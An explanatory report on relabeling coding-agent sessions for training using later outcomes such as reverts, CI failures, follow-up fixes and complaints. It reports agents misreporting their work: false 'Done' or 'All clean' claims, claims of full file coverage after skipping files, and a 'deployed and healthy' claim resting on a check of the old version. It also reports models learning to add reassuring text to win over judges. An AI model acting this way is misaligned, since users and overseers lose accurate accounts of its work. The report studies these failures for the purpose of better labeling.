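# Relabeling coding-agent sessions with later outcomes such as reverts, test failures and bug reports

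## Session-end labels and the outcomes that arrive later

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to search a repository (a project's code and its history of changes), edit files and run commands. A developer types a request, and the agent works on it over many steps, then reports that it has finished. The companies and research groups that build these agents keep records of this work and train later models on them, so a person or program has to sort the good records from the bad. They often do this using only what is visible when the work stops. Better evidence tends to arrive later, such as when the overnight tests run or a customer opens a file that the new code produced. Relabeling means revising the first judgement in light of that evidence.

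### What a session contains

A session is one continuous record of a user working with a coding agent: the messages on both sides and the agent's tool calls and edits. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 13 prompts and more than 100 tool calls per session. More than 45% of the tool calls are shell commands.

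A record that long usually covers several pieces of work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 38,241 conversations between users and coding agents into 151,837 segments, about four per conversation. A segment starts with a user request, includes the agent's actions and their results, and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. The user's next message starts a new segment, although it may well be a comment on the previous one.

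At the end of a segment, the agent normally writes a completion message reporting what it did, checked and achieved. Developers seldom follow every step, and Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report often becomes the developer's main account of what has changed. Of the 435 reports they annotated, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

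### How sessions become training data

Papers on training usually use the term "trajectory", which *SERA* (2026) defines as the sequence of actions, observations and reasoning from one run of an agent on a task. A trajectory corresponds roughly to one segment. Developers use trajectories to improve a model in two main ways.

One use of session-end labels is filtered fine-tuning, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard recipe: generate several attempts at each task, keep the ones that solved it, and train the model to reproduce them. Failed attempts contribute nothing to training. The usual filter is a test suite or a judging model, according to *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *Marathoner* (2026) ran 53,000 tasks under three agent programs, scored each run 1 if it passed every unit test and 0 otherwise, and fine-tuned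 on the 40,820 runs that scored 1.

Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. The model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward for the attempt, and has its weights adjusted to make higher-reward behaviour more probable. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, does this with live users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company serves a version of its Composer model to customers, converts their responses into rewards, and releases an updated version as often as every five hours.

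If a failed session is labeled a success, fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the failure, and reinforcement learning rewards it. Models also adapt to whatever rule generates the reward, including its unintended effects. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Through monitoring, Jackson and colleagues found that training had pushed the model toward asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and they changed the reward.

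### Labels from the end of the session, evidence from after it

On a benchmark, a test suite written in advance determines the label. An ordinary working session has no such suite, and Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the feedback that does exist as sparse, delayed and noisy, so developers have to infer whether the session succeeded. A session-end label is a success or failure label inferred only from what is visible when the session ends.

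Much of the inference relies on how the user reacts. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had a language model mark each user reply in conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant as positive, neutral or negative toward the work before it. A reply that accepts the result and immediately adds a new requirement counts as approval. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, report that Cursor treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in a stack trace (the printout that a crashing program leaves) as a reliable sign of failure. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the whole conversation, with a summary of the tool calls, and had it rate the session's success from 0 to 100. User replies like these come after a completion message but still within the session, so labels based on them are session-end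 labels.

A downstream outcome is an event after the session that bears on whether the work was sound. Examples include a revert (a change that undoes an earlier change), a later fix by a colleague, a customer's complaint, and a failure in continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run when somebody submits or merges code. These events differ in what they show, and a single event can provide several kinds of evidence. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses the example of a failed integration test, a test of whether parts of a system work together. The evidence includes the failure itself, the stack trace that helps to locate it, the tool calls that led up to it, and the revision of the repository for which the result holds. A developer who stores only the word "failed" loses most of the information needed to connect the failure to a session.

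### An invented example, and some notation

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the function that exports a company's data to a file. The agent edits the function and reports "Done, all tests pass". The user thanks it, and the session ends and is added to the training data as a success.

On day 1 a nightly integration test fails. On day 2 another developer edits the same file for unrelated reasons. On day 4 a colleague commits a fix to the export. On day 12 a customer complains about the exported data, and on day 13 the team reverts the agent's change.

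Five symbols make it easier to discuss cases like this one.

- W stands for whether the work is sound, 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. Nobody observes W directly.
- M is the completion message, here "Done, all tests pass".
- S is the session-end label. The user's thanks and the agent's report give S = 1.
- O(t) is the set of events seen by day t, counting from the end of the session. O(0) is empty. O(4) holds the failed test, the other developer's edit and the fix; the edit belongs there because it affects how one reads everything after it.
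- L(t) is the label after relabeling, given whatever O(t) holds.

People or models work out S from a record that includes M, so a more confident M can move S from 0 to 1 without changing W. The main attraction of relabeling is that the events in O(t) come from a test runner, a colleague and a customer, and need not depend on the agent's claims.

### Three forms of relabeling

The simplest form of relabeling is overwriting. L(t) equals S until an event occurs that the developer has decided to count, and then it takes a new value. In the export case, L(0) = 1, and L becomes 0 on day 1 if any failed test counts, or on day 13 if only a revert counts. A label can also change from failure to success, when a user leaves annoyed but the code turns out to be fine.

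A yes-or-no label depends on the rule used to assign it, and reasonable rules can give different results. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured code survival at the merge, the share of a segment's lines still present in the final merged change. They tried two rules for turning that share into a label. The first counts a segment as a success only if every line survives, while the second requires at least half. A segment with 60% of its lines in the merged code is therefore a success only under the second rule.

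Replacing the label with a probability avoids the abrupt flip. L(t) becomes the estimated chance that the work is sound, given the session and the events so far:

L(t) = P(W = 1 | session, O(t), t)

The day t appears separately because two weeks without a reported problem are better evidence of success than one hour. In an invented example, L might be 0.9 when the user says thanks, 0.5 after the nightly failure and 0.05 after the revert. L can be used as a weight on the session in fine-tuning or as a fractional reward in reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team used similar weights in training, but based them on user replies rather than later outcomes. They weighted text from positively received rounds by 1.2, neutral text by 1 and text from negatively received rounds by 0.8.

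Advertising has dealt with a version of this problem for years. An advertiser wants to predict which clicks lead to a purchase, but the purchase may come days or weeks after the click, and a system that retrains daily labels a click "no" if no purchase has followed yet. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) states that a click that leads to a purchase is mislabeled whenever less time has passed since the click than the purchase takes to arrive. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, replace the premature "no" with w, the probability that a purchase will still arrive. The training loss then counts the click as w of a "yes" and 1 − w of a "no". They prove that if w is correct, the expected loss equals the loss from the final labels. This holds because, among many similar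 clicks that have gone equally long without a purchase, a share w will eventually lead to one.

To estimate w, they pretend that data collection stopped earlier than it did, take the clicks that had not led to a purchase by that earlier cutoff, and check which of them did by the real one. A developer of coding agents could do the same by taking the sessions whose changes had not been reverted by day 2 and checking which were reverted by day 30.

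The parallel with advertising is limited in two ways. First, the late event in advertising is a good outcome, so fixing labels too early produces false failures, whereas a revert or complaint is a bad outcome, so fixing them too early produces false successes. Second, the advertiser wants to predict the purchase itself, but a revert is only evidence about W. Waiting long enough therefore settles whether a click led to a purchase, but it may leave a developer with only a well-informed guess about W.

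The remaining form keeps both labels. S stays unchanged, and a second field holds L(t), now computed from the later events alone. On day 13 the export session has S = 1 and L = 0. This combination identifies sessions in which a satisfied user received work that later failed, and overwriting would have lost it.

Several teams already record paired judgements. The Qwen Team's labeling model records what the user expressed and, in a separate field, whether the user's verdict was fair, and the two can differ. Both fields come from the conversation, so this is a precedent for recording two labels but not for using later outcomes. Heule and Katz do use a later outcome. They compare versions of Cursor's agent software using both a model's reading of the user's replies and Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's proposed changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Wang, Chen and colleagues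 train a critic, a model that predicts from the session record whether the work succeeded, on 24 features of the interaction together with merge or survival outcomes where these exist. Keeping both labels postpones the decision about how to combine them, because a training run eventually needs one number for each session.

### What the export example leaves open

It is unclear which of the events should count. The fix on day 4 could have repaired a real defect or made the kind of small adjustment that any new code needs, and we can't tell which from the existence of a commit alone.

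It is also unclear whose fault the trouble was. The other developer's edit came after the nightly failure, so it can't have caused it, but someone else's change could have, because a nightly run tests everything that entered the repository that day. By day 12, the customer's complaint has at least three possible causes: the agent's code, the edit of day 2 and the fix of day 4. The team may have reverted the agent's change only because that was the quickest way to restore a working export.

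The‌ timing of the label change also matters. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. At one update every five hours, about sixty new versions could appear between the end of the export session and the revert, and S = 1 would have affected the model long before the revert. Waiting for later outcomes, however, means training on older data. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe this trade-off between fresh data and correct labels in advertising, and it applies here too.

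The closing sentence is the hardest part to label. Standard fine-tuning, as the Qwen Team describes it, applies the same loss to every token (a word or piece of a word), so with S = 1 the model learns to write "Done, all tests pass" just as it learns to make the edit. O(13) is the same whether the agent ran the unit tests and saw them pass, with the integration test not due until night, or ran no tests at all. Setting L(13) = 0 therefore removes credit for the sentence whether it was honest or false. If the export had happened to work, an agent that ran no tests would have kept that credit.

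## How labels inferred at session end go wrong

A session-end label can mark unsound work as a success (S = 1, W = 0), as in the export example, or sound work as a failure (S = 0, W = 1). In filtered fine-tuning, the second error removes a good example from the training set. How often each error happens depends on what the developer infers the label from.

### Inferring success from the user's behaviour

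The easiest signals to collect come from the user: the tone of the last message, whether the user had to ask again, whether they abandoned the session, and whether they kept the edit. A language model can read the whole transcript and weigh these signals together.

Labels based on the user's tone miss many problems. Yang and colleagues studied exchanges in which a user challenged a claim in a completion message and the agent conceded that it was wrong. They had a model label the emotion in 849 user messages from these exchanges and then reviewed its labels. Of these messages, 40.28% expressed dissatisfaction and 51.24% were neutral. In a random set of 849 messages from other sessions, 17.90% expressed dissatisfaction. Users who have caught a false claim often reply with a plain question. One asked how the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, and a model used to detect annoyance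 could easily miss a message like that.

Retries and corrections have the opposite problem, because they are too common to separate bad sessions from good ones. In SWE-chat's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Many of these users were steering the work rather than rejecting it. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one it makes when it has finished a plan and is about to start, so those users changed direction before it touched any code. That call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

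When a user stops replying, the log often doesn't show what happened. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 breakdowns that led a developer to object in 20,574 real sessions. Only 9.33% of these breakdowns had a resolution visible in the log. In the other cases, the user may have fixed the code by hand, given up, or stopped caring. The researchers excluded silent rejection from the study because chat logs don't show it.

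Keeping the edit is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how closely the user reviewed it. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code with sessions in which user and agent both contributed. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in the first group and 55.9% in the second. Semgrep, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. The researchers note that users in the first group may have kept more code because it better matched what they wanted or because they reviewed it less closely. If they reviewed it less closely, labels based on acceptance would favor code that got less review.

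A model that reads the transcript can also find failures that aren't there. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract every breakdown it could support with quotations. The same model then checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and rejected 46% of the 29,896 results. The researchers inspected 100 records by hand and saw two recurring errors. The model flagged conduct it judged to be poor when the developer had not complained, and it blamed the agent for failures based on files or tool output missing from the log. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining breakdowns to be genuine. Scoring a whole session is a different task from extracting breakdowns, but a model doing it reads the same incomplete record and could make the same mistakes.

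### Session ratings and committed lines in SWE-chat

The largest public set of session-end ratings comes from SWE-chat, where the rating model gave 87.5% of sessions a score of 50 or more out of 100. Baumann and colleagues also had two people rate each of 100 sessions, and the average rating was 50 or more for 88 of them. The mean human score was 78.3, against 73.2 for the model over the whole dataset. These similar results suggest that the model's scores are at about the right level overall, but they don't show that people and the model agreed on particular sessions, or that either would have noticed a defect that surfaced a week later.

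Another SWE-chat figure looks much less favourable, with only 59.4% of agent-written lines reaching a commit (a recorded change in the repository's history). This doesn't conflict with the rating, which measures how far the agent met the request in each session, not how many lines were kept. If an agent writes 100 lines and 60 of them end up in the commit after the user asks for something simpler, code survival at the commit is 60%. The user may still be delighted, and a judge might well score the session at 90.

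Some successful sessions produce no code. Understanding existing code was the most common specific request in SWE-chat, at 18.2% of prompts, and in 25.0% of sessions humans wrote every committed line. Such sessions can receive high ratings, but the 59.4% figure excludes them. It also covers only the 47.7% of sessions whose committed lines the researchers could attribute unambiguously.

The survival rate also depends on the denominator. The 59.4% is a share of everything the agent wrote, including lines it later replaced itself. Of the lines present when the agent finished, 65.4% survived to the commit. Most of the loss came from users, who deleted 29.8% of all agent-written lines before committing. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 the code did not come back in any form, so most were real discards. But users can discard working code for many reasons,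 and can commit broken code without knowing it.

Both figures probably make the agents look better than they are. Developers contribute their logs along with their commits, so when a user abandons an agent's output entirely, the session never enters the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if every missing session scored zero, the mean rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 with 10% of all sessions missing, and to 51.2 with 30% missing. The sample also changes quickly. Between the April and September 2026 releases, SWE-chat more than tripled, the share of lines reaching a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The researchers advise others to validate the model-generated labels before relying on them.

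### Warning signs in the transcript and what happened later

A developer might hope to do better by looking for specific mistakes instead of asking for an overall score. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested how well such signs track success. They had o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, mark segments for the 24 features mentioned earlier, such as skipped tests or a frustrated user. The model saw the agent's work and the user's next message, if there was one, but nothing about the code's later fate. For each yes-or-no feature they then calculated

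Δ = P(success | sign present) − P(success | sign absent).

They did this for user sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and for SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, two benchmarks that use tasks from real repositories and run tests to check the agents' work. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Sign | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
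| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
| Insufficient analysis of existing code | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| Same failed action at least three times | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| User frustration or complaint | n/a | n/a | +1 |
| User request to remove or revert work | n/a | n/a | −13 |

On the benchmarks, success rates were about 15 to 21 percentage points lower when the main failures of agent behaviour occurred. In real sessions, the same failures had little association with outcomes, which were slightly better when the agent repeated a failed action. User frustration had no detectable association with outcomes. Only requests to remove or revert work, which the model detected in 193 segments, had a large effect.

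It isn't clear which outcome the real-session column uses. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested two. One was whether the team merged the pull request, the proposed set of changes to which the segment contributed. The other was whether the code survived at the merge, with half of the lines as the threshold. In their appendix, they report a single set of real-world results without naming the outcome. They connect the −13 points with code survival in their discussion, but the counts fit merging better. The detections of four types of user reply add up to 7,584, which is more than the 5,349 segments with a survival label but fewer than the 9,750 with a merge label. The annotating model was normally supposed to choose only one type, but it could choose two when a message had distinct parts, so the counts aren't conclusive.

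If the outcome is merging, every segment linked to a pull request gets the same label. A segment with skipped tests then counts as a success if a later segment repaired the damage, which would pull the effects toward zero. If the outcome is code survival, a request to delete code leads more or less directly to missing lines, so the −13 points partly count the same event twice.

The small effects are a good reason not to assume that a warning sign validated on a benchmark will work as a label for real sessions. They don't prove that transcripts contain little information about quality, since a noisy outcome would also produce small effects.

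### How often the completion message is wrong

In many sessions, the agent itself makes the clearest statement about whether it succeeded. Yang and colleagues examined these statements using two separate samples, and the headline figures measure different things.

To see how often messages go wrong, the researchers randomly drew 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one complete report from each session that had one. They had 435 reports after removing those that were out of scope or that they could not classify. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, the 37.24% quoted earlier, and more than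 one in 100 of those. They present this as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

The other sample shows what kinds of errors occur. It starts from problems that Tang and colleagues had already found in their logs, and keeps cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted or corrected the error. The researchers could classify 339 of these claims, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. That percentage is a share of errors the agent admitted or corrected, not of all reports. The share may differ among errors that nobody noticed, since users will spot a feature that still fails more readily than a faulty technical explanation.

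Overstatement took three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent declared something complete when a required part was missing. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. In 71 claims, the code failed under a condition that the message had promised to cover. The remaining form, with 56 claims, treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. An agent tested a plugin on its own, with a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt. (A claim could belong to more than one form.)

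The smaller categories were misreported observations (13.3%), faulty technical explanations (12.4%), and evidence credited to the wrong source, file or version (8.3%). In one case of the last kind, the agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the older version, which was still running.

Most of these agents had done real work, so a judge looking for edits and passing tests would have found plenty. To discover the problem, the judge might have needed to compare repository addresses or version numbers.

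Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on the threshold. The research group Transluce, in a count cited by Baumann and colleagues, found overselling of task success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues count any unsupported claim, including a wrong total in an otherwise accurate report, which probably explains much of the gap. Among the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues collected, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of breakdowns fell.

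Controlled experiments don't rely on users to notice misleading reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and recorded which files each agent opened. The standard was lenient, since seeing a single distinctive line counted as covering a file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the final response claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading response (the two shares add up to slightly less because of rounding).

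Models differed in how they misled. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59.0% of its incomplete runs but never silently omitted the gap in coverage. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and silently omitted the gap in 65.9%, so a check for false statements alone would have missed most of its misleading reports. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. These were review tasks, and agents that write code may misreport at a different rate.

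### What a clean report is worth

The results in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) can be used to test how accurate an agent's completion message is as a label. The researchers gave nine models long programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests determined whether each step passed. The researchers also classified 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named specific problems but stopped anyway, and 19% ended without a report.

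A report is "clean" if the agent says the work is complete and mentions no gaps. Agents also wrote clean reports for 73% of passed steps, and 65% of all steps failed. If a developer labels every step with a clean report a success and every other step a failure, these rates give roughly the following counts per 100 steps.

| Label from the report | Step passed | Step failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean report (S = 1) | 26 | 34 |
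| Any other ending (S = 0) | 9 | 31 |

Of the 60 steps labeled successful, 34 failed, which is the 57% that Zeng and colleagues report. Overall, the label is right for 57 steps out of 100, fewer than the 65 that would be right if every step were labeled a failure. The rule also discards nine good steps because the agent mentioned a gap or ended without a report.

The tasks were unusually hard, and a clean report is more likely to be accurate where failure is rarer. If only 20% of steps failed, and agents wrote clean reports for failed steps and for successful steps at unchanged rates, about 15% of clean reports would cover failed work. That is only modestly below the 20% one would assume without reading the report.

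The message is also more informative for some models than for others. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave a clean report, the step had failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% across all its steps. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its clean reports added almost no information about whether a step had failed. A developer who trains on sessions from several models and labels them all by the same rule would get labels of very uneven quality.

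Many of the unsuccessful agents checked their work, but against their own reading of the request. In one task, an agent building a program to lay out web pages passed every public test and still gave some elements the wrong size. The public tests had 2 cases for that feature, while the hidden ones had 22. A judge who verified that all the public tests passed would have confirmed the wrong label. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, saw a similar gap when they asked coding agents to build other agents. When the builder scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases it could see, its product averaged only 9.9 on cases it had not seen.

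In other failed steps, the evidence was in the transcript. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that got an invalid number where the documentation specified zero, accepted it because the older code behaved the same way, and stopped with more than three hours left. A judge could have caught that error at the end of the session by reading the tool output closely instead of relying on the agent's summary.

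### Whether judges credit confident wording

A wrong completion message does the most damage to a label if the judge relies on it. There is some evidence that model judges do, although little of it comes from coding sessions. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Laksh Advani, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, for the finding that these judges can rely on surface signs of completion, including confident closing language. Advani compared agents' claims of completion with actual results on tau2-bench and AppWorld, two benchmarks that simulate customer service and everyday apps. The size of any effect on judges of repository work is therefore uncertain.

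Yang and colleagues also describe two cases from training. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model learned to predict what a tool would return, and a judge scored its predictions. The model began adding assurances of success to the predicted output, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. In another project, SALMON, an assistant began ending its answers with remarks that they were helpful or perfect, so the developers added a rule against self-assessment. Neither model was writing completion messages about code, but both cases suggest that training can teach a model to add reassuring text when a judge scores such text too highly.

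Some judges are harder to persuade. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model compares pairs of answers. Persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, although attacks that exploited the structure of the judge's instructions worked. Confident claims may therefore be more persuasive when they accompany real work. Completion messages usually describe real edits but also make a claim that the edits don't support.

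A label's accuracy probably also depends on what the judge can see. SWE-chat's rating model had only a summary of the tool calls. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". A later run showed that the same line could appear alongside errors. A judge working from a summary of that command would have had little evidence beyond the agent's own words.

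A direct test of whether the completion message affects the label would have a judge score the same coding session several times, with only that message changed. Yang and colleagues propose comparing an overstated report, an accurate one and an excessively cautious one, but they have not yet run the test. The work should get the same score each time, so any difference would measure how much the wording had moved the label.

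## What reverts, test failures, follow-up fixes and complaints each show

Later outcomes depend less on the agent's wording than labels assigned at the end of a session do, but an event such as a revert can follow sound work (a false alarm) or fail to follow unsound work (a miss). The balance between these errors depends on the kind of event and how a developer searches for it.

### Reverts

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Git's revert command writes a default message that names the commit being undone, so researchers tend to find reverts by searching commit messages. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) searched the Linux kernel's history for the word "revert" followed by a commit identifier. Such reverts followed 2.81% of the patches in one group and about 0.3% of those in two others.

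A revert shows that somebody with control over the code preferred the project without the change, at least for now. The reason may not be a defect. According to *The Sound of Silence* (2020), Linux developers revert features that are defective, incomplete or have unwanted side effects, and they can bring back a refined version in the next development cycle. A team might also revert sound work because its plans changed, for instance when it postpones a feature's launch, and labeling that work as bad would be a false alarm. Similarly, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that low priority was among the reasons developers declined to merge agents' fixes.

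Commit messages often leave out the reason for a revert. *ReDef* (2025) used reverts in 22 C and C++ projects to collect defective code changes. Its checks cut 6,257 candidates to 3,164, mostly because the reason for the revert wasn't specific enough.

Even when the reason for a revert is clear, the right label may not be. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) sorted 500 commits that reverted agents' changes by reason. Unintended side effects and overengineering accounted for 22.33%, code that did not work correctly for 22.13%, poor code quality for 17.71% and trouble with dependencies (the outside packages a project relies on) for 12.47%. An overengineered function may do exactly what the user asked, so whether its removal should change the session's label from success to failure depends on what the agent's developer means by sound work.

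Those 500 commits come from a study of 33,580 agent pull requests, of which 2.66% contain at least one reverting commit. Oukay and colleagues describe the reverted changes as unsuitable after integration, but they count reverts inside the pull requests, which developers normally write before the merge. The 2.66% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often teams revert agent code after merging it. It probably includes many changes of mind during development, and it may include pull requests opened only to undo older changes.

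Two other studies address that question more directly. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests from agents and humans for 90 days, looking for revert-style messages on commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) measured how often developers reverted individual commits. The table compares the three sets of figures.

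| Author of the code | Pull requests containing a reverting commit (Oukay and colleagues) | Merged pull requests with a revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | Reverted commits, with the human rate for comparison (Khosravani and Mockus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.7% | 6.1% | n/a |
| GitHub Copilot | 7.6% | 12.5% | n/a |
| Devin | n/a | 14.5% | n/a |
| Cursor | n/a | 11.4% | n/a |
| Claude Code | n/a | 10.5% | 1.1% (human 1.6%) |
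| OpenHands | n/a | n/a | 1.38% (human 1.03%) |
| Aider | n/a | n/a | 0.17% (human 0.90%) |
| Humans | n/a | 11.5% | see left |

Claude Code's revert rate is about ten times higher in one column than in another, partly because a pull request can contain several commits, any of which can be reverted. The search method probably contributes too because, as Kraishan describes it, it would count any revert that touched the same file within 90 days, even a revert of somebody else's change. An agent that works on frequently edited files would therefore look worse than it is. The human rate of 11.5% has the same weakness.

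Kraishan found that the odds of a revert were half as high for Codex as for humans and 1.31 times as high for Devin, with no clear difference for the other three agents. But only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the full dataset came from the same repositories as the human ones, so Codex's low rate may partly reflect less active projects.

Searching commit messages for the word "revert" also misses reverts that developers don't label as such. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) examined bug fixes to code that developers had earlier refactored, meaning restructured without intending to change what it does. In 9% of cases, the fix restored the code to how it was before the refactoring, and none of these cases involved an explicit revert commit. In one, a developer restored an old calculation and left a comment that this was for backwards compatibility.

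### Failures in later test runs

A later CI failure is a CI run that starts after the session ends, includes the session's change, and fails. It shows that the repository, with the change in it, broke a written rule. The rule may concern behaviour, such as the correct total on an invoice, or something cosmetic, such as the spacing of the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a failure that led a developer to restyle 128 lines that Devin had written. Counting every later CI failure as a failed session would put that case in the same category as a corrupted export.

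Some failures have nothing to do with the change. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with exactly the same code, perhaps because it depends on a slow network, the time of day or the order in which other tests ran. Small rates of flakiness add up quickly in a large suite. Suppose each of 2,000 tests fails for no good reason once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure in a nightly run is

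1 − 0.9999^2000 ≈ 0.18.

Almost one night in five would then produce a false alarm, and every session merged that day could receive a bad label.

Rerunning a failed test with and without the session's change helps show whether the change caused the failure. If the test fails every time with the change and passes every time without it, the change is very likely the cause. If it fails both ways, the problem was there before the change. Mixed results on both versions suggest a flaky test. However, an agent can also write unreliable code, such as code that reads a file another process may not have finished writing. A test of that code might fail one run in twenty, and a developer who discards every inconsistent failure would discard this evidence too. It takes many runs of both versions to notice that the failures started with the agent's change.

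Tests miss a fault when none of them covers it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had made to fix performance problems. Nine produced no significant improvement or made the program slower on the main workload. In 17 of 28 fixes, the tests that came with the change also passed on the code without the fix, so CI would stay green whether or not the fix worked. In 14 of the 30 changes, newly generated tests over the changed lines revealed a change in behaviour that the description had not mentioned.

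There is less evidence on how often agent code causes later CI failures than on how often teams revert it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studied about 33,000 agent pull requests and found that the unmerged ones failed CI more often. This links CI failures to rejection, but it does not show how often code causes failures after it has passed its checks and been merged.

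### Follow-up fixes

A follow-up fix is a later commit that changes the session's code to correct a defect. A genuine fix points to a particular fault, which a revert often doesn't, but it is weaker evidence against the session as a whole because the team kept the work and repaired it. A one-line correction to an otherwise sound 400-line feature is a poor reason to teach a model that the entire session was a failure.

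It is hard to know why someone made the change. Many projects start commit messages with a tag such as "fix:" or "feat:" (for a new feature), and researchers often rely on these tags or on words like "bug" to identify fixes. The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines started with "fix:", so keyword rules count it as a bug fix. Rahman and colleagues tested such rules and three language models against 618 hand-labeled commits. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the models 0.69 to 0.71. Two people labeling the same commits scored 0.68, so the models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other.

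The keyword rules mostly erred by finding too many fixes. They labeled 584 commits as fixes that all three models agreed were adaptations to a new environment, or agreed were improvements. The opposite disagreement occurred for only 57 commits. A better keyword classifier, used by Khosravani and Mockus, was right about 91% of the commits it called fixes in a sample of 288. It also missed 18% of the real fixes, perhaps because people repair defects in commits that they describe as something else.

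A follow-up edit can also be a false alarm when the agent is continuing earlier work. For example, an agent builds an export for one file format on Monday and the team merges it. On Wednesday the agent extends the code to a second format under the message "fix export for spreadsheets", though nothing was wrong with Monday's code. Rahman and colleagues looked at 20 commits in which Devin changed its own merged code and found that 14 belonged to the original work. Seven continued the same feature or fix, and seven were the next item in a series of similar pull requests. For Copilot, only 6 of 20 belonged to the original work. Across all such commits, Devin typically returned to its code after 2.8 days and Copilot after 42. The samples are small and 12 of the Copilot commits come from one repository, but they show that a quick second edit need not mean the first was bad.

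Estimates conflict on how often agent code needs fixing. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2026) looked for a verified fix to the same file within 30 days after a pull request was merged. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones across 218 repositories.

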